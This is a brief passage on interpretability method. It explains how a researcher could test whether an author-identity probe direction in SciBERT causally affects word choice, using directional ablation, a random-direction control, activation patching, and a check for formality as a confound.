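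The researcher can then take the passage's vectors inside the model, remove the direction that the author probe uses, and see whether the effect disappears. Removing a random direction of the same size should make less difference. Another option is activation patching, which would replace vectors from Ito's passage with vectors from Weber's. Even a clear effect could be due to formality, since SciBERT may give a higher probability to "elucidate" after any formal passage. The researcher would have to repeat the test with passages by other authors who write as formally as Ito but prefer "explain".
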